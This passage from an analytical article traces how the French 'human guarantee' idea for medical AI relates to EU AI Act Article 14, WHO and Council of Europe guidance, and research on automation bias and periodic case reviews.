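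Le Quotidien du Médecin repeated the claim in a report on the Commission's proposal, saying that Article 14 introduced the human guarantee, which Ethik-IA had promoted since 2017. It then attributed to Ethik-IA a list of aims, such as fully understanding the system and being able to interrupt it at any time. The list closely matches the draft article, so Ethik-IA was probably summarising the Commission's text, but a reader could easily have concluded that the Commission had adopted Ethik-IA's list.

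In his interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, Gruson made the broader claim that the Act resulted from years of thinking that began with the revision of the bioethics law in 2017. This is hard to defend as a history of the Act. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is older, and the Commission named European bodies as the main sources of the expert group's work. The Act also regulates policing, recruitment and border control, which had little to do with a French debate on bioethics. The claim is more plausible as a description of how Gruson and others in French health policy came to the subject.

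Gruson's 2018 warning that doctors might simply approve an algorithm's recommendations does describe what Article 14 calls automation bias. But researchers had studied that problem in aviation and other fields since the 1990s, so the Commission could have known about it without a French source.

Better evidence may exist in the responses to the White Paper consultation, the impact assessment for the 2021 proposal or the French government's negotiating positions, none of which have been checked. If the Commission cited a submission from Ethik-IA, or France asked to add the human guarantee to the draft, the case for Gruson's influence would be much stronger.

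## The human guarantee in international health AI rules since 2024

Since 2024 the human guarantee has fared better at the WHO than in the EU. The WHO dropped the name "human warranty" when it summarised the idea that year, but it also recommended "human oversight colleges", which sound much like Gruson's human guarantee colleges. The EU postponed Article 14 before it had applied to any medical device. In France, Ethik-IA has been organising reviews of cases handled with AI, which give some idea of what the principle can achieve.

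### "Human oversight colleges" at the WHO

In January 2024 the WHO added to its 2021 guidance with *Guidance on large multi-modal models*, which covers the kind of AI behind recent chatbots. These models can take in and produce text, images and other data. Much the same team produced the new guidance. Reis and Pujari led the work, Malpani was again the lead writer, and Vayena and Majumder still chaired the expert group. Gruson was again an observer, this time listed under Luminess. The only other observer was Lee Hibbard of the Council of Europe, whereas the 2021 guidance had eight observers.

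The WHO restated its six principles in a box. Under responsibility, it kept the core of its 2021 definition of human warranty, including the points of human supervision, but dropped the term. This adds little evidence of Gruson's influence, because the WHO was summarising its own earlier text.

A chart of recommended measures is stronger evidence. One measure for models in use reads: "Facilitate public participation through human oversight colleges to ensure appropriate use". English speakers rarely call a review panel a "college", but *collège* is an ordinary French word for one. Gruson often translates *garantie humaine* as "human oversight", so his *collège de garantie humaine* becomes a "human oversight college" in his own English.

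The WHO left the college out of its 2021 guidance but included it in 2024. The distinctive wording and Gruson's role as one of two observers document his influence, although the WHO did not record who proposed the phrase, and Malpani could have taken it from Gruson's publications.

Gruson designed his colleges to re-examine case files, but the WHO's chart presents them as a form of public participation. In the chart, the WHO does not specify who would sit on them or whether they would look at individual cases. Independent audits after a model's release, a separate measure, are closer to the checking Gruson had in mind.

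### Other international texts

*Rapport sur l'application de l'intelligence artificielle dans les soins de santé* (2024), a Council of Europe report on AI and the relationship between patients and doctors, never uses "garantie humaine", even in its French edition. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The group of seven that wrote the report did not adopt the term even though it included Emmanuel Didier of France and the WHO's Reis and consulted French experts. The report instead calls for "contrôle humain significatif" (meaningful human control), a phrase it credits to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body whose earlier work the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines drew on.

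Like Gruson, the Council of Europe wants patients to know when AI plays a part in their care and to be able to ask for a second opinion. But Gruson wanted a more specialised colleague to look at the algorithm's proposal, whereas the Council of Europe wants an opinion that, where possible, does not rely on AI. This better protects patients from a second doctor simply agreeing with the software. The group based patients' right to information on the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which predates Ethik-IA by twenty years. It did not propose a panel to review past cases.

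The group also suggested that professionals could be exempt from liability for harm caused by an AI system if they follow their training and the instructions for using it. This would partly address Uzan's complaint that the French bill would hold doctors responsible for decisions they could not check.

"Human warranty" is also missing from the WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper on using AI in health policy-making. The WHO instead recommends "human oversight" and "human-in-the-loop" checkpoints, audits after deployment, and oversight teams that include specialists in fields such as sociology and ethics. Reis, Pujari and Malpani contributed, but the acknowledgements do not name Gruson. The term's absence suggests that it never became the WHO's usual term for human control. It does not mean that the WHO has rejected the idea for medical AI,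 because the paper is about policy-making rather than patient care.

### The delay to Article 14

The AI Act originally set Article 14 to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the makers of diagnostic software, and hospitals do not yet have the matching duty to assign trained staff to oversee it.

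The Act's human oversight requirements may never apply directly to most medical AI software. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would move medical devices to another section of the Act's list of regulated products. For products in that section, oversight requirements apply only if the EU writes them into that product's own rules. If the proposal becomes law, human oversight of medical AI will depend largely on what the Commission adds to the device rules.

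### Gruson's claims before Paris councillors

On 23 April 2024, shortly before the AI Act's final approval, Gruson spoke at a hearing on AI and health organised by the city of Paris. According to the transcript, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la santé* (2024), he said the human guarantee was now in both the French bioethics law and the Act. He linked it to Article 14 for designers of AI systems and to Article 26 for users, including hospitals and the city itself.

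Gruson also hinted that he had taken a direct part in the negotiations. He said "we" had obtained a text that was not cut off from innovation, because the human guarantee was built into CE marking, the approval a medical device needs for sale in the EU. A company that invested in human supervision, he said, would find it easier to get the mark and to renew it when a learning system changed. He did not explain who "we" were or whom they had persuaded. Researchers could check the records of the negotiations for evidence of his role, but his statement alone cannot establish influence.

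His claim about the United States is weaker. He told the councillors that President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had adopted the same principle of human oversight, which he saw as transatlantic convergence. He gave no evidence that American officials had heard of the human guarantee, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Gruson again had a commercial interest, because Ethik-IA was designing compliance procedures for the Act and had a contract to support the national training association for hospitals. He warned the councillors that the deadline would be "brutal" if the city did not prepare, and suggested that Paris could be the first city with a real human guarantee for AI.

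### Case reviews in practice

At the hearing, Gruson also gave his most detailed account of a working review. A nurse films a patient's mouth with a smartphone, at home or in a care home, and software made by the French company Dental Monitoring decides whether to call in a dentist. For four years, Ethik-IA had drawn 30 files at random from those the software had already assessed. Four dental surgeons with no ties to the company, appointed by the dentists' association UFSBD, examined them on a secure platform.

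The panel met every three months at first and later every four. Gruson said that it had led to corrections to the software, but that most corrections concerned human practice. The association could then ask for more training. He gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how many mistakes the dentists found or whether patients benefited. He also did not mention patient representatives on the panel, although his original design included them.

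Gruson did include citizens in another kind of college, which local authorities were beginning to ask Ethik-IA about. Professionals, experts, designers and citizens' representatives would decide together how people should supervise an AI system. He called this a place for participatory democracy. The WHO had given its "human oversight colleges" a similar role three months earlier.

Other schemes involved much more checking than the dental one. At night, emergency staff at the Saint-Joseph hospital in Paris used software to look for injuries on X-rays, and radiologists checked the results one or two days later. A planned scheme in Ajaccio would have people review 25% of trauma cases, chosen at random. For mammograms, Gruson thought specialists should recheck every image. In 2019 he had described reviews of 20 or 30 files, but by 2024 the amount of review depended on the risk.

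### Can people supervise AI?

Paul Hatte, a Paris councillor, told Gruson that human checks could cancel out the benefits of AI. He said software might work out where a cancer began by analysing its metastases, which a doctor could not do. A doctor who had to verify the answer would either call it wrong or admit they could not check it.

Gruson agreed, and said this was why he spoke of a human "guarantee" and not human "verification". Reviewers could check a sample whose size depends on the risks and benefits. Sampling makes people less likely to block a correct answer, but it does not help them judge an answer they cannot check. A later review can help them do so only if the correct answer has since become known, for example because surgeons have found the original tumour.

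Doctors may also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a research review for the French data protection authority, found evidence of both problems. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without recommendations from a machine-learning system. The two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the system alone. When the system disagreed with an expert panel, and so counted as wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who did not.

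In that study, people did not improve on the system when it was right and did not reliably correct it when it was wrong, which raises doubts about both Article 14 and the human guarantee. However, the patients were fictitious, and agreement with a panel is an imperfect measure of the right psychiatric treatment.

Also in 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either AI or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. Even so, bad advice made their diagnoses worse whatever the label, so blind faith in machines may not be the cause. Barot suggests that the cause may instead be that the doctors saw the advice before forming their own view. If so, warning doctors about automation bias, as Article 14 in effect requires, may help less than asking for their opinion first.

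Human oversight may not count in law if the person overseeing a system always follows its output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but according to Barot they relied on the scores so consistently that the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors never depart from the software.

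Explanations do not always solve the problem. A doctor might have to redo the whole calculation to check a numerical risk score. Barot also describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which a model diagnosed clinical cases from images. Its final answers were sometimes more accurate than doctors', but it often misread the images and gave faulty reasons for correct diagnoses. A doctor who checked the reasoning could therefore reject a correct diagnosis.

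### How much periodic review helps

Reviewing past cases at least brings in people who did not make the original decision. How many errors they find depends mainly on how many cases they check. In the invented example of the eye hospital, the software cleared 4,100 patients a year, 50 of whom had disease it had missed. The table applies three of Gruson's review rates to those patients' scans, assuming reviewers pick scans at random and recognise every missed case.

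| Review rate | Cleared scans reviewed per year | Missed cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 every four months, as in the dental scheme | 90 | About 1 |
| 25%, as planned in Ajaccio | 1,025 | 12 or 13 |
| All, as for mammograms | 4,100 | 50 |

The smallest review would probably reveal that the software misses disease, but it would leave about 49 of the 50 patients undiagnosed. Checking every scan would find them all, but it would require much of the labour that the software was meant to save. Full checking could still be worthwhile where specialists are scarce, because patients would get a first result at once and the specialist could check the scans later and from elsewhere. Gruson made this case for mammograms in rural areas and poor urban districts.

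A small review is even less useful for measuring over-trust. Gruson put the reliability of image-recognition systems at 94% to 96%. At 95%, the software would make four or five errors in a year's 90 files, too few to show whether the doctors in charge usually correct or accept them.

The reviewers can be swayed too. If they see the software's answer before they look at the file, they may lean towards it just as the first doctor did. Barot favours arrangements in which people form their own judgement first. In one, a person and an AI system assess the case separately, and a panel or another expert settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from which. They would do this before the decision takes effect, whereas a human guarantee college meets months later. But a college could do something similar by hiding the software's answer until its members had recorded their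 own. That would suit Gruson's original plan, in which the college was to consider what people would have done without the algorithm.

Publicising the errors that a college finds might lead doctors to ignore the software's good advice if they hear only about its failures. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the humans made up to twice as many errors.

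A college could reduce this risk by circulating examples of the software's successes as well as its failures. In 2022, Mozannar and colleagues showed people typical cases where an AI system was reliable and others where it was not, and the participants became better at deciding when to rely on it. They were answering questions about written passages, so the method still needs testing with doctors, but the files a college reviews would be a natural source of examples.
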